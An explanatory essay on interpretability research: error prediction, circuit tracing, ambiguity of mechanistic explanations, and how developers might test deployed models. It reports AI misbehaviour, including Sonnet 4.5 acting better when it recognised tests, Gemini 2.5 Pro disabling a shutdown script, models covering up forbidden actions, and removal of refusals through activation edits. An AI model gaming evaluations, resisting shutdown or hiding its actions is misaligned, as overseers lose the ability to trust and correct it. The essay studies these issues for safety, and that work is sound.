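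The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but errors are usually much rarer in actual use. Suppose a model gets 9 per cent of 1,000 answers wrong, and a predictor catches 78 per cent of the errors while also flagging 22 per cent of the right answers, which is roughly what an AUC-ROC of 0.86 allows. The predictor would flag about 270 answers, of which only about 70 would be wrong. It could still be worth using if a person can check the flagged answers quickly.

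*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that extends the question to difficult mathematics. Entrants must predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem will also solve most variants of it, such as versions with different side lengths for a triangle. Štefánik and colleagues planned to use at least eight leading models from an AI mathematics contest, with 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the test.

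In a trial on a small sample with one eight-billion-weight model, a probe predicted robustness correctly 58 per cent of the time (margin of error 7.5 points), and a classifier using the model's confidence while it reasoned was correct 69 per cent of the time (margin of error 10 points). Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The margins are too wide to tell which predictor is better. Neither used a causal account of how the model solves the problem. Entrants may use outputs, internals or both, so the competition is a fairly direct test of whether causal knowledge helps on hard problems. The organisers scheduled the final ranking for 1 December 2026.

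In computer vision, *Inside-Out* proposes measures based on circuits, the causal connections between a network's internal parts. Developers could use these measures to choose between models before release, or to monitor a model after release when the new images are unlabeled.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. They collected examples of unexpected behaviour from ordinary model responses and measured how often each behaviour occurred before and after an edit to the prompt. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because two parameters had misleading names, and they tested whether renaming the parameters would prevent it. An AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the exchange and estimated the chance that a given edit would change the behaviour.

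Some agents could use one of three tools for reading the model's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a larger set of features, and the other two described activations in words. All three had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had deliberately altered. In this test, agents with any of the tools predicted no better than agents that only read the exchange. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agent.

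Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed whether one caused the other. The agent had to guess, and the output sometimes misled it. This fits with Huang and colleagues' results, since their best method changed the activations and observed the effect, whereas these tools only read the activations. The studies also differ in that Karvonen and colleagues looked at thousands of varied behaviours with no known mechanism, which is closer to what someone auditing a deployed model faces.

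Anthropic uses tools like these in the safety reports it publishes with new models, sometimes to support claims about a model's reasons, such as that it regarded a way around its permissions as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would have held back if it had regarded the step as forbidden, and Karvonen and colleagues think readings of activations are limited evidence for that. Their test covered mostly simple behaviours, and they note that the tools may do better on sophisticated ones, such as deceiving a grader. They recommend checking causal claims by changing the prompt or the activations where possible.

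After training on behavioural data (the measured results of prompt edits), two models became substantially better at predicting how edits would change their own answers. They also improved on a kind of test that was not in the training data, in which the prompt contained a hint about the answer and the model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer.

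## When a mechanistic account fits the behaviour but may be wrong

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing down any steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it for 36 + 59 and then asked how it had got the answer. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This account describes a mechanism and correctly predicts 95, but when the researchers traced the computation, they found that the model had used a different method.

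### Two ways to add 36 and 59

To trace a computation, Lindsey and colleagues first train a replacement model that imitates the original's activations. For Haiku it has 30 million features, each active on only a few inputs and often easy to label. The researchers then map which active features influenced which others on the way to the answer. For this sum they found separate paths for the size of the answer and for its last digit:

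| | Carrying the one | Traced computation |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 | Numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 |
| Size | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | About 36 plus about 60 gives a sum near 92 |
| Answer | 9 tens and 5 ones make 95 | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 |

Both methods give the right answer to any two-digit sum, as long as the estimate of size is close enough. Even a mistake might not show which method was used. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95, and so would a model whose estimate slipped from 92 to 89, if it chose the nearest number ending in 5. Sums without a carry would make a better test. For 32 + 57, an estimate of 95 instead of 89 would lead to 99, an error that forgetting to carry can't explain.

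The researchers could test this more directly by changing the features. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98. That is consistent with adding 9 to 9 for the last digit, but carrying would also give 98 for 39 + 59, so the answer alone doesn't show which method the model used. The better evidence is that the estimate of about 92 stayed mostly intact. In the school method the tens depend on the last digits through the carry, so disrupting the last digits should have affected the tens too. Another result fitted less well, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

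The traced features also appeared outside arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as the account implies.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. Its explanation is a good description of how people add.

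Their own account is also limited, since tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The map also describes the replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a copy with exactly the right activations on familiar text might produce them by a different mechanism and fail on unfamiliar inputs. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

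### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often summarize a mechanism as a circuit, a small set of a network's parts and connections that can produce a behaviour on its own. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual tests pick out only one explanation. They chose networks small enough to search almost exhaustively and trained them on simple logical functions.

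One of these was XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These methods use different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit from a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and found 85 that made no mistakes on their own. They then looked for logical steps that matched the activations in each of these circuits and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

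In the other search, they started with two recipes for XOR and looked for neurons that might carry out the steps. They tested each match by copying activations from one run into another, much as Huang and colleagues did with the price checks. A match passed only if every copy changed the answer as the recipe predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each recipe, so a perfect score on this causal test did not show which recipe the network used.

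As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had just one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent did in the second. Méloux and colleagues conclude that current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation.

The totals overstate the number of different algorithms, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Tiny networks with one easy task may also be unusually ambiguous. When the researchers trained a network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Large language models perform far more tasks, which might reduce the number further, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show that it does. They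 still found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

Biologists face a similar problem with models of cells. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) describes models in which most combinations of parameters can change by orders of magnitude with almost no visible effect on the output. A forecast can therefore be right even if many parameters are wrong, but the true mechanism is harder to identify.

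### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers had already found that networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1. Its networks used 59 numbers instead of 12.

Some networks used the Clock, which is Zhong and colleagues' name for a method that Nanda and others had described earlier. These networks placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

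Other networks used a method that Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza. These networks also placed the numbers around a circle, but they took the point halfway between the two being added. The halfway point for 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre as the one for 12 and 1, because both pairs add up to 1 on a 12-hour clock, so each line corresponds to one answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because the halfway point is always the centre. The networks reduced these errors by combining several circles with the numbers in different orders.

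When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores for possible answers. The Clock formula accounted for 75 per cent, even though the network did not use the Clock algorithm. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have thought it a fairly good explanation and treated the rest of the variation as noise.

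*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that both methods carry out the same more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and several groups together single out one. On this account, whether the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms depends on how detailed the description is.

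### How interventions narrow the choice

Two explanations can seem to fit a network's behaviour equally well until someone changes the network. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, two features both seemed to represent green, and both were active when a model named the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature mattered for colour codes in computer programs. When the researchers inhibited it and asked for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

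He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out when experiments like this can settle a claim. Let D be the average evidence that one trial provides against the closest rival mechanism that would make the claim false. If the experimenter will accept a probability α of wrongly confirming the claim, the average number of trials must be at least

ln(1/α) / D

For a 5 per cent risk of error, ln(1/α) is about 3, so a D of 0.1 requires at least 30 trials. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. Fresnel in 1818 and Stokes in 1846 gave different accounts of the ether inside moving glass or water, but both implied the same speed of light there. Measuring that speed therefore could not distinguish the two accounts, because D was zero.

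He and colleagues built two networks with identical outputs, one with loops and one without. The outputs alone could never distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

They then tested seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. A typical claim was that copying the outputs of at most two attention heads from another prompt would switch the model's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. They confirmed 220 of 223 such claims. Models with the same accuracy could need different numbers of heads. To recall a country's capital, one model with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads, while both a smaller and a larger model from the same family needed three.

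These results show that certain heads are enough to switch an answer, but not what those heads compute. Two different sets of heads can also both be enough. The 220 confirmed claims are therefore compatible with the ambiguity Méloux and colleagues found.

### How interventions mislead

Switching off neurons can show that a model depends on them without showing what information they carry. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons that affected how well a model named capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while switching off random neurons did not reduce it. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The first result fits the account that these neurons store facts about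 capitals, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

Yavuz also studied questions that require two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying 12 neurons' values from the first-step question often made a model answer with the intermediate fact, here France. In 28 cases across three models, copying all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer, but between one and eight of them were enough, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28, two groups with no neurons in common could each produce this effect. Someone who had found only one of these groups could easily have mistaken it for the mechanism.

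Duplicate pathways can also hide a real cause. If either of two pathways can produce an answer, removing one may change nothing because the other takes over. An intervention can also activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, so that the answer changes as predicted but for the wrong reason. Makelov and others raised this objection to copying activations in 2023, as Méloux and colleagues describe.

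*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. It reports that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends repeating an analysis on a randomized network to see whether the same finding appears.

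A mechanistic account can also depend on the choice of method. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the circuit behind one task in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using thousands of combinations of settings from published work. A fixed rule turned each of the 7,561 resulting circuits into a short statement about where in the network the work happened and how many parts it involved. The statements differed for 73 per cent of pairs of circuits. The most common statement placed the work in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers. Some of these differences came from circuit size, but among circuits of the same size, 27 per cent of pairs still differed in location, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. This suggests that the method had found something real, but two competent analysts could still give a regulator contradictory reports.

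### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to continue a repeated sequence. They used common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of word generally worked with the other. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The tests were able to detect a difference, since they did so in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

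Mahale disputes that this explains the GPT-2 results, because those circuits' behaviour agreed barely more often than chance. Both findings could be right, because Makou and colleagues mainly varied the words, while Mahale also varied the methods for finding and judging circuits. Circuits that work interchangeably may be versions of one mechanism, but researchers have to test whether they are interchangeable.

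Méloux and colleagues suggest that requiring a unique explanation may be too strict. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. The comparison applies to explanations of a network only if they also agree wherever someone intends to use them. If two accounts of a model match on every test so far but differ on unfamiliar requests, a developer who relies on the wrong one will mispredict how the model handles those requests.

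Others defend partial explanations because they are useful. In 2024 Wu and others answered the objection about dormant pathways by saying that their explanations still helped to predict and control the model. For example, He and colleagues report that in five models, removing a single direction from the activations reduced refusals of harmful requests from between 65 and 91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. A company considering whether to publish a model's weights should know that refusals can be removed this way, even if nobody can explain how the model recognizes a harmful request. Prediction and control do not always go together, however. In Li and colleagues' work, attention patterns predicted which rule a network would follow even when the heads that produced them did not help it follow that rule.

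Lorentz's 1892 derivation is an older example of a partly successful mechanism. He got the right drag coefficient by modelling matter as charged particles on springs. Quantum theory later replaced that model, but light does make charges in matter vibrate, as he assumed. An account of a neural network could likewise be right about which parts affect an answer and wrong about what they compute. Lorentz could not test his model by removing the springs from a piece of glass, but researchers can alter the parts of a network one at a time or in groups and see what changes.

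## Should AI be held to the physicists' standard?

Physicists could use Fresnel's formula without knowing what happened inside moving glass or water, and little depended on their finding out. AI researchers disagree about whether a record of correct predictions is also enough for AI systems, or whether developers need to know what happens inside them.

### What AI researchers expect from the internals

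Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour without understanding the mechanisms that produce it. His best argument is that a developer can question a model and watch what it does, but a deceptive model would also give reassuring answers. He compares this to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may turn up something but is unreliable. He hopes for the equivalent of a medical scan that would have a good chance of revealing a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and in April 2025 he bet that it would exist within five to ten years. Sharkey and colleagues set a similar aim with their definition of understanding, which extends to arbitrary inputs.

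Researchers were then a long way from such a scan. Anthropic had found just over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3 per cent at best. Even a partial scan can find a problem, though. In an exercise Amodei describes, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams identified it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

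A scan that finds nothing is harder to interpret. James Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, meaning aims or conduct that the developers did not intend, "but failure to do so tells us little". The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, describes a more modest hope of detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. If those figures are taken literally, three separate scans would all miss a concept within the tool's reach only once in a thousand times. But if an intention to deceive is among the tenth of concepts that the tool never detects, no number of scans will find it.

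In December 2025 Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind proposed a different test for interpretability research, based on whether it helps with a measurable task. Three of them, Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, had been among Sharkey's co-authors earlier that year. Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests fell unexpectedly to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in them. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts and found a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent a great deal of effort, did no better than this method. Nobody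 had more than a very incomplete account of how the model recognised tests.

The DeepMind team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. It expected classifiers built from interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar inputs, but they generally did not. In another project, the team did not need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a list of mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and saw that the model could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they added an instruction to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. Nanda's team no longer thinks that examining a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour.

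Measurable tasks can mislead too. The team notes that a lie detector that catches only open admissions could score perfectly in a test and miss real deception. One commenter on the team's announcement objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that demanding results within ten years discourages such work. The history of the drag formula partly supports this. In 1890 astronomers already had every prediction they needed about moving lenses, so Lorentz's work on charged particles would have looked useless to them. That work led him to local time, which Einstein later reinterpreted. But Nanda's team also accepts research whose main result is a surprising prediction that comes true, at least if it bears on safety, and Lorentz's correction for dispersion was a prediction of this kind. Zeeman did not measure the correction until almost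 twenty years later, however, so Lorentz would still have missed the ten-year deadline.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the aim of tracing causes step by step, which is how Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field. They argue that large networks are complex systems like the weather or the brain, and that meteorologists do not forecast rain by following molecules. They also say the approach has a poor record, citing a 2023 effort in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task. Those parts explained less of the model's performance when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can strengthen or weaken, for example to make a model more honest.

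The Sonnet 4.5 result, which came later, supports this preference, since the direction that Lindsey's team subtracted is such a pattern. Weather forecasting is a less helpful comparison because forecasters do use a mechanism, on a larger scale. They ignore individual molecules, but their computer models calculate the movement of air and moisture from physical laws.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes the premise that a network's small parts make little sense. Researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network. In a network with the same size and training data but a later, improved design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, and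 he presents the general conclusion as a working hypothesis.

Researchers who label neurons still have to show that the labels help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as methods that need training.

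Lindsey's December 2026 reasons for studying models' internals do not depend on a complete mechanism. One is that models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI also found when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such an incident already know what the model did, so a forecast does not help them. They want to know what caused it, to prevent it from happening again. Given Karvonen and colleagues' results, they can hardly rely on activation readings alone to find the cause, and would also have to change the prompt or the activations and rerun the model.

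These researchers all think a model's internals matter, but they disagree about how detailed a description of them is worth having and whether an incomplete one can ever show that the model is safe.

### Where the comparison holds

Scaling laws, like Fresnel's formula, can be used without settling on a mechanism. A developer can forecast the loss of a slightly larger model trained on the same data without choosing among the proposed explanations. If all of those explanations turn out to be wrong, the measurements and the fitted curve will remain, as Fresnel's formula did after physicists abandoned his ether.

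In both cases, it is reasonable to trust the formula close to the conditions in which people have tested it. A physicist who refused to use Fresnel's formula until someone explained it would have waited until at least 1892.

### Regularities that depend on training

The drag formula follows from the relativistic rule for adding velocities, so it applies to any slow-moving transparent material, including those nobody has tested. Physicists in 1886 benefited from this without knowing it. Michelson and Morley could also combine their evidence with Fizeau's from 35 years earlier, because the properties of water had not changed.

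A model's habits depend on how its developer trained it, and another training run may produce different ones, as happened with Li and colleagues' bracket models. A company that replaces its model with a new version therefore cannot assume that the old version's record applies to the new one, even if the two have the same name and similar scores.

This difference calls for a stricter standard than the physicists needed, at least for evidence about a single model. A pattern that appears in many separately trained models, as scaling laws do, deserves more trust, but no known principle guarantees that the next model will follow it.

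### Internals that researchers can read and change

Nobody could take the ether out of a piece of glass to see whether the drag disappeared, so it would be unfair to blame physicists for not running that test. An AI developer can remove the part of a model thought to cause a behavior and check whether the behavior disappears.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information in them. The researchers used this method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without stating this in its output. Training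 rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so they checked these findings by other methods.

Access to a model's internals raises the standard for developers, because skipping an easy check is harder to excuse than being unable to make one. It also gives them less reason to wait for a complete mechanism. For example, Lindsey's team could change the relevant activations to find out, within the limits of that experiment, whether recognising tests affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour.

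A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually sees only the model's inputs and outputs, much as Fizeau saw only the light that had passed through his tubes. It has to rely on its own tests and on reports from the developer or from independent inspectors who have seen more of the model.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Fizeau took precautions against his own expectations, but he had no reason to worry that watching the bands would change how far they moved. A language model may respond to signs in its input that it is being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 did. If it does, its results describe how it behaves in tests, and more tests of the same kind will only measure that behavior more precisely.

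A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence about the behaviour developers most want to exclude, such as deceit or sabotage, than it would be about water. More realistic tests help. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced a new version of the auditing tool Petri, with changes meant to make its scenarios harder to recognise as tests. But later models may be better at recognising them, so developers also have reason to look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test.

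### Attackers and rare errors

Nobody gains anything by finding water in which Fresnel's formula fails, but many people try to make language models give answers that the developers have forbidden, and they choose their requests for that purpose. Suppose ordinary users get such an answer once in ten million requests. An attacker who finds a wording that works half the time can repeat it and share it, so the developer can't use the rate for ordinary users to estimate how often attackers will get forbidden answers.

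Amodei points out that developers can discover these weaknesses only by trying things until one works. He hopes that knowledge of the internals will let them block every such attack systematically, but nobody has shown that this is possible. Attackers who have a model's weights may also be able to use that knowledge to remove the model's refusals. The standard for a service open to the public should therefore include tests by people trying hard to break the service, and a plan for when someone succeeds. A model that only sorts a company's old invoices needs less protection of this kind.

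Rare errors also matter more in some uses than in others. If a model makes no serious errors in 10,000 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a system that takes a million actions a month would make about 300 serious errors a month. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in a million, with the same confidence, a developer would need about three million tests without a serious error.

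High stakes call for stronger evidence, but a mechanistic account may not be the best way to provide it. Amodei expects interpretability to help developers put limits on a model's possible errors. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an explanation short enough to understand will leave out unusual cases, where the dangerous errors often occur. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that people who look for explanations may overlook exceptions. Making errors less harmful may be easier than predicting or explaining them. For example, a company can accept a less reliable model if it keeps backups and has a person approve every deletion.

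### Mechanisms too large to grasp

An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes less than a kilobyte. Reading one terabyte of ordinary text at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take about 1,300 years. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, developers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. *The limited upside of interpretability* similarly argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it there.

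These arguments support lowering the standard in one respect, since requiring a complete account of a model's mechanism before anyone may use it would in practice ban every large model. But they apply mainly to complete accounts, and most questions are narrower. Explaining why a model refuses a certain kind of request requires describing only the parts that make a difference to the refusal, just as Laue explained the drag without describing the water's molecules.

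Laue, however, had a general principle to work from, and nobody has found a comparable one for the behaviour of language models. Researchers instead have to trace the relevant parts of a model, and more than one circuit may fit what they find.

### Three questions about one model

Suppose a travel insurer uses a language model to answer customers in English and to approve small claims. The model handles 50,000 requests a month, including 5,000 claims. The manager has three questions about it that need different kinds of evidence.

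The manager first wants to know how many mistakes to expect next month if the requests stay much the same. Staff can mark a random sample of last month's answers. If 60 out of 2,000 are wrong, the error rate is 3 per cent, with a margin of about 0.75 points either way, so the insurer should expect roughly 1,100 to 1,900 mistakes. Much like a telescope maker who used Fresnel's formula, the insurer can make this forecast without knowing the internals. But the forecast does depend on the model and instructions staying the same and the customers staying similar, so staff should mark a smaller sample every week to check for changes.

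The insurer then decides to offer the service in Portuguese. The English sample is little guide to how the model will do, but the insurer can test it directly before the service opens by collecting Portuguese requests and having Portuguese speakers mark the answers. If 40 out of 500 are wrong, the error rate is 8 per cent, with a margin of about 2.4 points, which is clearly worse than in English.

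Knowledge of the model's internals is more useful when the insurer cannot test every language in which it might receive claims. Amodei mentions circuits that show how a model shares concepts across languages. If the same internal features represent a policy's exclusions in English and Portuguese, and changing them alters the decision in the same way in both, the developer has some reason to expect the model to apply the rules consistently. The model may still make other mistakes, such as misunderstanding a regional expression for theft. Huang and colleagues' results give some support for using causal features here, but in their one test with a new language, the model's confidence predicted its errors almost as well as those features did.

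Finally, the manager asks how the model behaves when nothing in its internal state marks the situation as a test or an inspection. Suppose the developer runs 2,000 trial claims in which the model could save effort by approving the claim without opening the documents, and it does so in 10. That rate of 0.5 per cent suggests about 25 unchecked claims a month.

Suppose activation readings indicate that the model recognised 1,900 of the trials as tests, and all 10 failures were among the other 100. The relevant failure rate is then 10 per cent, or about 500 claims a month. With only 100 unrecognised trials, the true rate could be from about 5 to 18 per cent. Errors in the readings can also make the rate look too low. If 95 of the recognised tests were misclassified as unrecognised, that group would contain 195 trials and its failure rate would appear to be only 5 per cent.

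The developer could also repeat the trials after removing the signs of recognition from the activations, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5. But the change might make the model careless through an unrelated side effect. Nanda's team considers it a central difficulty to distinguish side effects from the effect of removing recognition, and reports that many such changes stop a model from mentioning tests without revealing any difference in what it does. For comparison, the developer could change the activations by the same amount in random directions. If the model skipped just as many documents after those changes, the first result would be weak evidence that recognizing a test affects its behavior.

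The insurer can also use its own paid claims as evidence. Staff can pick some at random afterwards and check whether the model opened the documents, with nothing in the model's input to indicate an inspection. This is probably the best evidence of how the model behaves in real use, and the insurer can wait for it because a wrongly paid small claim costs little. A bank about to give the same model control of its payment system could not wait for real failures, and even if none of the 100 unrecognised trials had gone wrong, the true failure rate could still be 3 per cent.
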